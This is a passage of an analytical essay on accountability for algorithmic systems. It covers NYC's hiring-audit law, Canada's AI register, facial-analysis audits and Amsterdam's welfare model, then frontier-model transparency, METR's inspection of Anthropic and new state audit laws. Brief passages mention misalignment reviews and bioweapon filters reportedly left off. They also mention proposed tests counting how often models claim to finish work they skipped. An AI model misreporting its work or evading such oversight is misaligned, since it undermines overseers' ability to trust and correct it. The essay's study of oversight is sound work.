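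Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample, which can hide differences among the highest scorers. If 50 men and 50 women apply and 25 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But the ten highest scorers may all be men, in which case an employer that interviews only the top ten would interview no women.

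Published audits can also leave out low ratios for small groups. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are unstable, the rules allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An auditor could therefore omit these 17 women, and the published summary would show no ratio below 0.8.

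The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so even a very low ratio does not break it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, is mainly responsible for dealing with discrimination, and it usually acts on complaints.

### Null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report.

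An outsider cannot tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and a written test 25%. The law applies, but it would no longer apply if the employer swapped the first two weights, even though the same tool would still be scoring the same people. An employer with no report on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may have received a bad result and not published it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where investigators see no sign that an employer has complied but cannot tell whether it had to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to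 them.

The published audits may underrepresent bad results. Of the 18 reports, 13 were distinct, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose ten employers commission audits and five get bad results. If all five with good results publish but only one of the others does, the public will see one bad result in six, when the true figure is one in two. Selective publication of this kind would explain both the published ratios and what the auditors said, though Wright and colleagues cannot prove that it is happening.

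Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because anyone who wants to sue can use a published ratio of 0.72 as evidence. The fine for using a tool without publishing an audit is at most $547,500 a year, which is more than the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case about algorithmic hiring bias. But an employer that puts its chance of paying the maximum at 1% expects to lose only about $5,500.

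The process therefore breaks down early, because some employers never produce the information and others keep it from anyone who could hold them to account. The published reports are hard to find and use. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages or more, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. A job seeker who learns that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 also doesn't know whether the company's human recruiters would treat her any better, since no law requires employers to measure this.

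The law may still have had effects that nobody can count. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers stop and measure what their software does. Whether discrimination has fallen as a result depends on how fairly recruiters screen applicants in place of the software.

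Wright and colleagues suggest several changes to the law. It could cover any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the score, and employers could file their reports in a standard format in one public repository. These two changes would end most of the uncertainty about who has complied. They also mention a safe harbour, which would protect employers from being sued over what they publish. Employers would then probably publish more bad results, but the protection would also remove one of the few consequences of a bad result. A legal minimum for the impact ratio would avoid this difficulty if the city could also force employers to report.

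### The Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

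The department had relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) notes that it had received two. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone line, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Misdirected calls can explain only part of why the department received so few complaints. If three in four real complaints had also failed to reach it, two received would mean about eight made, in a city of more than eight million people. A likelier explanation is that candidates who never see a notice don't know that software scored them.

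The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and the way companies had posted the results. Both reviewers had the same public information, so oversight failed at the step of understanding it. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

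Publication helped somewhat here. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Outsiders had collected the reports for the regulator, and because the reports were public, a second reviewer could show how much the first had missed. But this method can only catch companies that publish something, since a company that hid a bad audit would not have been on either list.

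It is less clear whether the department had enough power. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no authority to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that it could but rarely did. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) supports the Comptroller's view in general terms, saying that the department has investigative authority and its commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department itself cited a lack of resources.

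The Comptroller's review partly succeeded in holding the department to account. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office and checks that companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to investigate fully the violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a poor reason for not looking because it had checked only 32 companies and missed most of the possible violations among them.

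### New York in 2026

Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given it more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

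The Council has also passed the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an office for AI oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. Hoodline reports that the office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. These steps should help the department receive and understand information, but they do not yet impose consequences on any employer. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as "quiet", while warning employers not to mistake this for safety.

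Two other states have designed their laws differently. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. This gives whoever reviews a complaint there a standard for judging a bad result, which New York's law lacks. Employers must also disclose their use of AI to employees, although in June the state postponed the rules on how to do so.

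Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices and does not require audits. Applicants will learn the tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have told rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is probably what most of them would want to know. But Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when hearing a discrimination claim. Careful testing can therefore help an employer there, whereas in New York it may only give the employer's opponents evidence.

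### Canada's AI register

New York's law leaves publication to each employer. In November 2025 the Canadian government instead released a central register of the AI systems in its own departments. *Bureaucratic Silences* analyses all 409 entries, which come from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. About 86% of the systems are intended for government employees, and many search documents, summarise text or translate.

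The register makes it easy to learn that a system exists. Anyone can read that the border agency has a tool called SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. But the entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the tool's matches. A traveller stopped because her name resembles someone else's would want to know whether an officer can dismiss a match and how often the matches are wrong.

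The register has similar gaps throughout. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify their data. Many describe gains in speed or efficiency without mentioning any risk or limitation, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the output. Canada also requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results, but the study cites an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 government tools had a public assessment.

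The government has published some information, but little that would let a forum judge a system. The register also does not oblige any particular body to read it and ask questions. *Bureaucratic Silences* calls the result "visibility without contestability". That seems a fair description of the entries, though the study did not examine what people have done with them, and the register was only a few months old. The register may prove more useful than it looks, because a lawyer or journalist has to know that a system exists before she can request its test results. It would be considerably more useful if each entry also gave the system's error rate, how often staff overrule it, and where to complain.

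### Visa applications

Canadian immigration officers use Chinook, a well-known spreadsheet-based tool, to view many applications at once and draft notes on them. The register may describe Chinook under another name, but it doesn't list it as Chinook, so a refused applicant who searches for that name will find nothing. Lawyers learned how the tool worked largely from evidence that the immigration department filed in a court case in 2021.

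The department has been more open about a separate system that sorts applications for visitor visas. It began using the system on applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to all overseas applications in 2022. In a published assessment, the department explains that the software can find applicants eligible in the simplest cases but cannot refuse anyone. Officers decide the remaining cases.

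What applicants can do with such disclosures depends on the courts. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant objected to the department's use of the Chinook software in refusing him. The Federal Court judge replied that an officer, not the software, had made the decision, and that he would ask only whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had played a part. Information about the tool had reached a court that understood it and could overturn a refusal, but the judge considered it irrelevant.

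That is a defensible way to judge one refusal, since a court should overturn an unreasonable decision regardless of who or what prepared it. But a sorting tool mainly affects who receives more scrutiny, and this effect is visible only across many cases. Suppose officers find a reason to refuse 10% of the applications they read quickly and 20% of those they read closely. If the software sends most applicants from one country for a close reading, more of them will be refused, and each refusal may look reasonable in court.

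### Facial analysis after public naming

Publicity has sometimes had quick effects, even without a regulator. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that labels faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries and published each company's error rates by sex and skin type. All three systems mislabelled fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

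Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, six months after those results came out, and added two companies. They reported their findings in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
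| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women. IBM's software had mislabelled about 94 of them in 2017 and mislabelled 46 in 2018.

All five links held for the three companies named in 2018. The researchers produced the information using only the access any customer could buy. Newspapers spread it, and readers needed no technical training to see that 35% was much worse than 1%. Customers could switch to competitors, and the companies released better versions. Jonathan Fox's remark that publicity works through shame fits this case well, because a company that sells image recognition has a reputation to protect.

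It is less certain how much the naming contributed to the improvement. In 2018 the two companies that nobody had named still made errors at about the rates the others had shown in 2017, which suggests that naming mattered. But nobody had tested those two in 2017. If Amazon, one of the two, had already cut its error rate from, say, 50% to 31% without any publicity, Microsoft and IBM would probably have made some of their progress anyway. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, so their systems could have improved more on those photographs than on others.

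The fault was also easy to fix without hurting business. A company could train its software on more pictures of darker-skinned women and sell a better product to everyone, without admitting liability or giving up a source of income. Harder demands took longer to have an effect. Amazon disputed the researchers' findings in 2019 and kept selling facial recognition to the police. It suspended those sales in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, so one study does not deserve all the credit.

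### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, that would avoid the kind of bias found in Rotterdam's. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025, after the city had opened its records to them. Smart Check was meant to flag welfare applications that needed investigation. The city documented the project openly, consulted critics and spent roughly €500,000 on it. It chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs, such as applicants' assets and whether they had claimed benefits before, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode.

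Tests on past cases nevertheless showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which greatly reduced the gap. In 2023 the city tried the new version on real applications for three months. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. In November 2023 the alderman responsible for welfare, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project.

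Here too, information led to consequences, but mostly within the city government. Officials produced the figures by running a trial, and the person who received them could stop the model. The journalists' article came out a year and a half later, so it cannot have caused the decision. Rotterdam had also suspended its model before reporters examined it.

The prospect of publicity may have influenced Amsterdam's officials more than actual publicity did. The Dutch government had resigned in January 2021 because the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam's officials knew that another scandal was possible and that outsiders were following the project. A council that represents welfare recipients had also opposed the project. Nobody can say whether the city would have tested the model as carefully without that pressure.

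The model was open and simple enough for anyone to follow how its 15 inputs added up to a score, but the new bias appeared only when the city used it on new applicants. This supports those who want trials more than explanations. Still, officials must be willing to act on a bad trial result. Ending a trial is easier than switching off a system that has already decided thousands of cases and whose errors might entitle people to compensation.

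### What the successes have in common

In both successes, someone measured a specific fault, everyone knew who was responsible for it, and someone could change or stop the system. The failures usually lack at least one of these conditions. Canada's register lists the responsible department but rarely includes a measured fault. The judge in *Haghshenas* could cancel a refusal but had no measurement of what the software did across many cases.

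New York is a harder case, because an impact ratio is a measurement, a published report names the employer, and the city can impose fines. But employers control the measurement. Local Law 144 requires them to pay for evidence that others may use against them, and leaves them to decide whether the requirement applies to them. Raji and Buolamwini, by contrast, had nothing to lose from a bad result, and Amsterdam had committed to a trial before it knew the outcome. New York also fines employers for failing to publish, so an employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.5 owes the city nothing under this law.

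Formal power can also fail. Civio was still waiting for BOSCO's code months after Spain's Supreme Court ordered its release.

These are only a few cases, and they became well known partly because their outcomes were striking. Other explanations fit them equally well. In both successes, the fault was cheap to correct or the system was cheap to abandon. If the low cost was decisive, publicity would do little about a profitable system that a company depends on, even if someone had measured its faults precisely.

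### A comparison that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether published information leads to consequences by extending Raji and Buolamwini's design to hiring tools. They would first test about a hundred tools with invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent ethnicity. They would then randomly divide the vendors into three groups, publish the first group's results by name, send the second group its results privately, and tell the third group nothing for a year. They would then retest every tool with applications that no vendor had seen.

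The second group would show whether companies fix faults once they know about them or only once the faults are public. The third would show how much tools improve without any pressure, the comparison that *Actionable Auditing* lacked. A regulator could also tell a random half of the vendors in each group to expect an inspection, which would separate the effect of publicity from the effect of power. The existing cases mix the two.

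If the change in bias over the year had a standard deviation of ten percentage points across vendors, the researchers would need about 32 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference between two groups. They might still underestimate the effect of naming, because vendors in the other groups would read about their competitors and might repair their own tools. The study would also raise an ethical problem, since job seekers would face some tools that the researchers had known to be faulty for up to a year. The researchers could reduce this harm by excluding any tool with a severe fault and publishing its result immediately.

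In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at a random half of nearly 500 industrial plants. The regulator's side assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution. Those reports went to the regulator and not to the public, so the experiment shows that reliable information can help a regulator with power over polluters reduce pollution. It did not test whether publishing the reports would have reduced pollution further.

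## Whether publication or outside inspection tells more about the most capable models

In Gujarat, the auditors reported to a regulator that could act on their findings. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide what to publish and which outsiders may inspect their models. These models are also harder to summarize than a hiring tool. No single figure, such as an impact ratio, describes a model that may write software, answer medical questions and help build its successor.

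The evidence on publication covers more than a dozen companies, while the evidence on inspection comes mostly from one developer, Anthropic, and one evaluator, the non-profit METR. The inspection evidence can therefore show what an inspector is able to find, but not whether such findings are typical.

### What thirteen companies disclosed

Researchers based mainly at Stanford University have graded AI companies on their openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. A company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators by disclosing the information the researchers specified for it. Thirty-four of the indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens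 after its release.

Researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information themselves. They used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed and checked its findings by hand.

The mean score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Most of the fall in the mean came from a change in which companies were scored, although Wan and colleagues describe it as a reversal of the progress made in 2024. Four companies entered for the first time and averaged 21.5, and five left, including the top scorer of 2024. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop of six points compared with seventeen for the overall mean.

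Even those six points are hard to interpret, because the researchers also changed the indicators for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new subjects and set stricter requirements for several old ones, so a company that disclosed the same information as a year earlier could lose points. These changes are less likely to explain the largest drops, 37 points for Mistral and 29 for Meta.

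Companies certainly became less open in some respects. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%. The index had seemed to work well the year before, when companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Like the facial-analysis companies, they responded to being graded by name, but many did not keep disclosing as much.

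Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers. An ordinary chatbot user cannot do that.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and what effect this has on the economy. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size. The companies disclosed more about their tests of capabilities and risks, but often in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a high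 score shows ability or memorized answers.

The index also measures whether a company has disclosed information, and gives little indication of whether that information is accurate. IBM's score of 95 means the company answered nearly all the questions.

### What downloadable weights leave out

A company can go further and publish the model's weights. This gives everyone white-box access, so anyone can test the model, examine the numbers inside it and retrain it. Researchers can also keep a copy and repeat each other's tests years later, whereas a company may withdraw or alter a model it runs on its own computers.

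People often call such models open source, but most don't meet the standard definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, asks for enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included this detail. Mozilla campaigns for open software and had no reason to exaggerate the gap.

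Suppose a doctor in Kenya shows that an open-weight model gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. She can measure the difference precisely and may be able to reduce it by retraining the model. But she can't find out from the weights whether the company collected too little Swahili text, filtered it out by mistake, or knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

Developers can release a model in full. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that published the weights, data and training code of its national model. The consortium trained the model on public supercomputers and had less to lose from helping a competitor than a company would. Commercial developers that publish weights often disclose little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index, although the five developers with open weights scored higher on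 average than the eight without.

Researchers also learn little about the strongest models from open weights. In September 2026 the top four models on a broad index of capabilities were closed and the next four were open, and Mozilla estimated that the open models were about four months behind. Researchers can study an open model to learn what kinds of fault to look for, but they still have to ask a closed model's owner, or test the model from outside, to find out whether it has the same faults. A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

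### Summaries of training data

California and the European Union have tried to force some openness about training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes both laws. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their data in twelve categories. These include where the data came from, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or private material. The EU's AI Act requires a public, "sufficiently detailed summary" of the contents. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the European rule, but California's law sets no penalty of its own.

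Readers have learned very little from the first summaries. In its summary, OpenAI says that it used publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Almost any developer of a large language model could publish the same sentence, and a novelist can't tell from it whether OpenAI used her book.

Companies have a good reason to be vague about their sources, since copyright holders are suing them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025, so a precise list could be very expensive. New York's employers have a similar but smaller problem when the city asks them to publish bias audits that job applicants could use in court. xAI has challenged the Californian law, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

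Orr thinks more detail would not be enough, because even a complete inventory of a dataset would not explain why anything was in it. Companies collect web pages with automatic programs called crawlers, and outsiders do not know how these programs select pages. The selection can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Developers also improvise a good deal when they build a dataset, but the documentation they write afterwards makes the process look orderly, so readers can't see where someone could have decided differently.

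This is persuasive for people who want to change how companies build datasets, such as speakers of a language that the crawlers neglect. It is less persuasive for the novelist, who only needs to know whether the dataset contains her work. She could find out with a search tool for authors, without any account of the company's reasons. Orr's example of OpenAI is mainly a failure to give detail. But he is right that it would be hard to use the law to get reasons from a company writing about itself. The reasons are mostly in emails, meeting notes and people's memories, and an inspector who can read the files and interview the staff has a much better chance of finding them.

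### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest inspection of a leading developer so far examined how much AI is speeding up the development of AI. No outsider could have answered that question, because the evidence is in a company's unreleased models, staffing and computing records. If models take over more of the work of building their successors, they may improve faster than anyone can test them or write laws about them.

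METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

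METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

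METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that a score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

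METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

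### What the August risk report had said

The inspection also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, and in August 2026 the company published a report on the risks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

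A reader of the public report would not have known that the company was so close to the threshold. The published sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but misleading, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

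The gap between the two versions is the best evidence for inspection. The information that revealed it was in the version Anthropic did not publish, so nobody could have found it from the published documents alone.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers of METR's assessment are in a similar position to readers of the August report. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

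The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second expert with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate. Without it, commentators could only repeat or doubt the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Nobody outside could check whether the redacted material made that more or less likely.

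Still, the terms were better than in METR's earlier work for the company (see table). The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| METR's publication in 2026 | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of its own testing | Review and edit it before METR signed it off |
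| 20 October, on misalignment | The company's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| 5 November, on the pace of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information, which METR could then disclose that it had done |

A company's right to interfere in an outside review does not prove that it interfered. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the September summary and approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions.

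But all this depends on the company's consent. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well, and these companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR could not have forced any of them to open their files. An evaluator that takes no money can still worry that a company will refuse further access after a harsh report, and the public would probably never hear about an inspection that a company refused.

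### The companies' case and Parliament's answer

In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

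The argument against publication is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy. A lender that hides its formula can't claim that publishing it would make bad loans more common everywhere. But if the evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research most, publishing it would show every competitor how to speed up their own research, which would accelerate the race that worries Anthropic and that METR was trying to measure.

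The safety and commercial reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a particular case. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the report, but said this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

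Byrne answers the argument about competitors, since a committee that keeps the report confidential would not speed up their work. Anthropic could object that politicians leak, that other parliaments would make the same request, and that MPs would struggle with evidence that had left specialists unsure. Those would be reasons to choose the reader carefully. The company already works with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute's staff could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions.

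The exchange also shows how little power this kind of inspection has. A parliamentary committee, the sort of forum Bovens had in mind, can formally demand documents but has few practical means of punishing a company that refuses. Another possible forum is inside Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one.

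The failure in that article's title became known because Anthropic disclosed it. The company says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. A confidential inspection would not have provided this benefit of publication. But this benefit depends on a company finding its own mistakes and being willing to admit them.

### Testing a model without permission

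Outsiders can also test a released model and publish the results, as Raji and Buolamwini did with facial-analysis software. Mozilla cites a public leaderboard where software developers vote on website code from competing models without knowing which model wrote it.

Neither METR's assessment of one company nor the transparency index helps a customer choose between products in this way. Outsiders could look for faults by the same method, for example by giving several companies' models the same long task and counting how often each reports finishing work it skipped.

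Such tests have limits too. Developers may train their models on tasks like the ones in a well-known test without making them better at anything else, and no test can cover everything that people ask a model to do. The most important limit is that outsiders can test only what a company has released, so they could not have learned from these tests how quickly Anthropic's unreleased models were improving. Published testing finds faults in a model's behaviour more quickly than inspection does, and its results are easier to check, but somebody has to see a company's files to learn what it knows, expects or has left out of its reports.

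### What the new state laws add

Three American states have begun to require some of what developers previously did voluntarily. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

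New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The leading companies earn far more, so a fine would hurt them mainly through the publicity.

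Both laws improve on voluntary disclosure because a company that says nothing is now breaking the law. They also require companies to report incidents to officials, who can keep the reports confidential, which removes one excuse for silence. But both laws rely heavily on companies' own accounts. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and officials can enforce that only if they find out what the company knew when it made the statement. The law's protection for employees may be the most useful part for finding this out, since employees can every day compare what the company says publicly with what it says internally.

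Illinois has gone furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They should make inspection routine rather than dependent on an invitation. How much they reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether state officials see the full findings or a version edited by the company. If they see only the edited version, they will be no better placed than Byrne's committee.

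The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so no company can have paid a penalty under them. California's has applied for eleven months, and no penalty under it appears to have become public. That could mean companies are complying, or that nobody has looked hard enough to find violations. The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. Under the AI Act it can request technical documents in confidence, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer.

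### Comparing readers with auditors

The Illinois audits will allow a direct comparison, because from 2028 the same companies will both publish safety documents and undergo inspection. Before each audit, independent experts could read everything the company had published and record which statements they doubted. The auditors would then check the same statements against the company's internal records. If the auditors kept finding misleading statements that careful readers had accepted, as METR did with the August report, that would be strong evidence for inspection. If the readers had already doubted most of the misleading statements, publication and a critical audience would be detecting nearly as much at a lower cost.

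If readers caught one in five misleading statements and auditors caught one in two, the comparison would need about forty statements for each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A few large developers might take several years to produce that many.

An audit that found nothing would be hard to interpret, because the company might have been honest or the auditors might have been careless. The state could test the auditors by arranging with a company to plant some false statements in the documents without telling them, then counting how many they caught. It would have to keep the false statements out of anything the public might rely on.

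Another group of experts could read only the redacted version of each audit and estimate the same quantities as the auditors, such as how much AI had accelerated the company's research. If their estimates were close to the auditors', the redactions would be hiding little of importance from the public. If their estimates were much further off or much less certain, the public would have to trust the auditors on the most important findings, and a regulator would have good reason to demand the full version.
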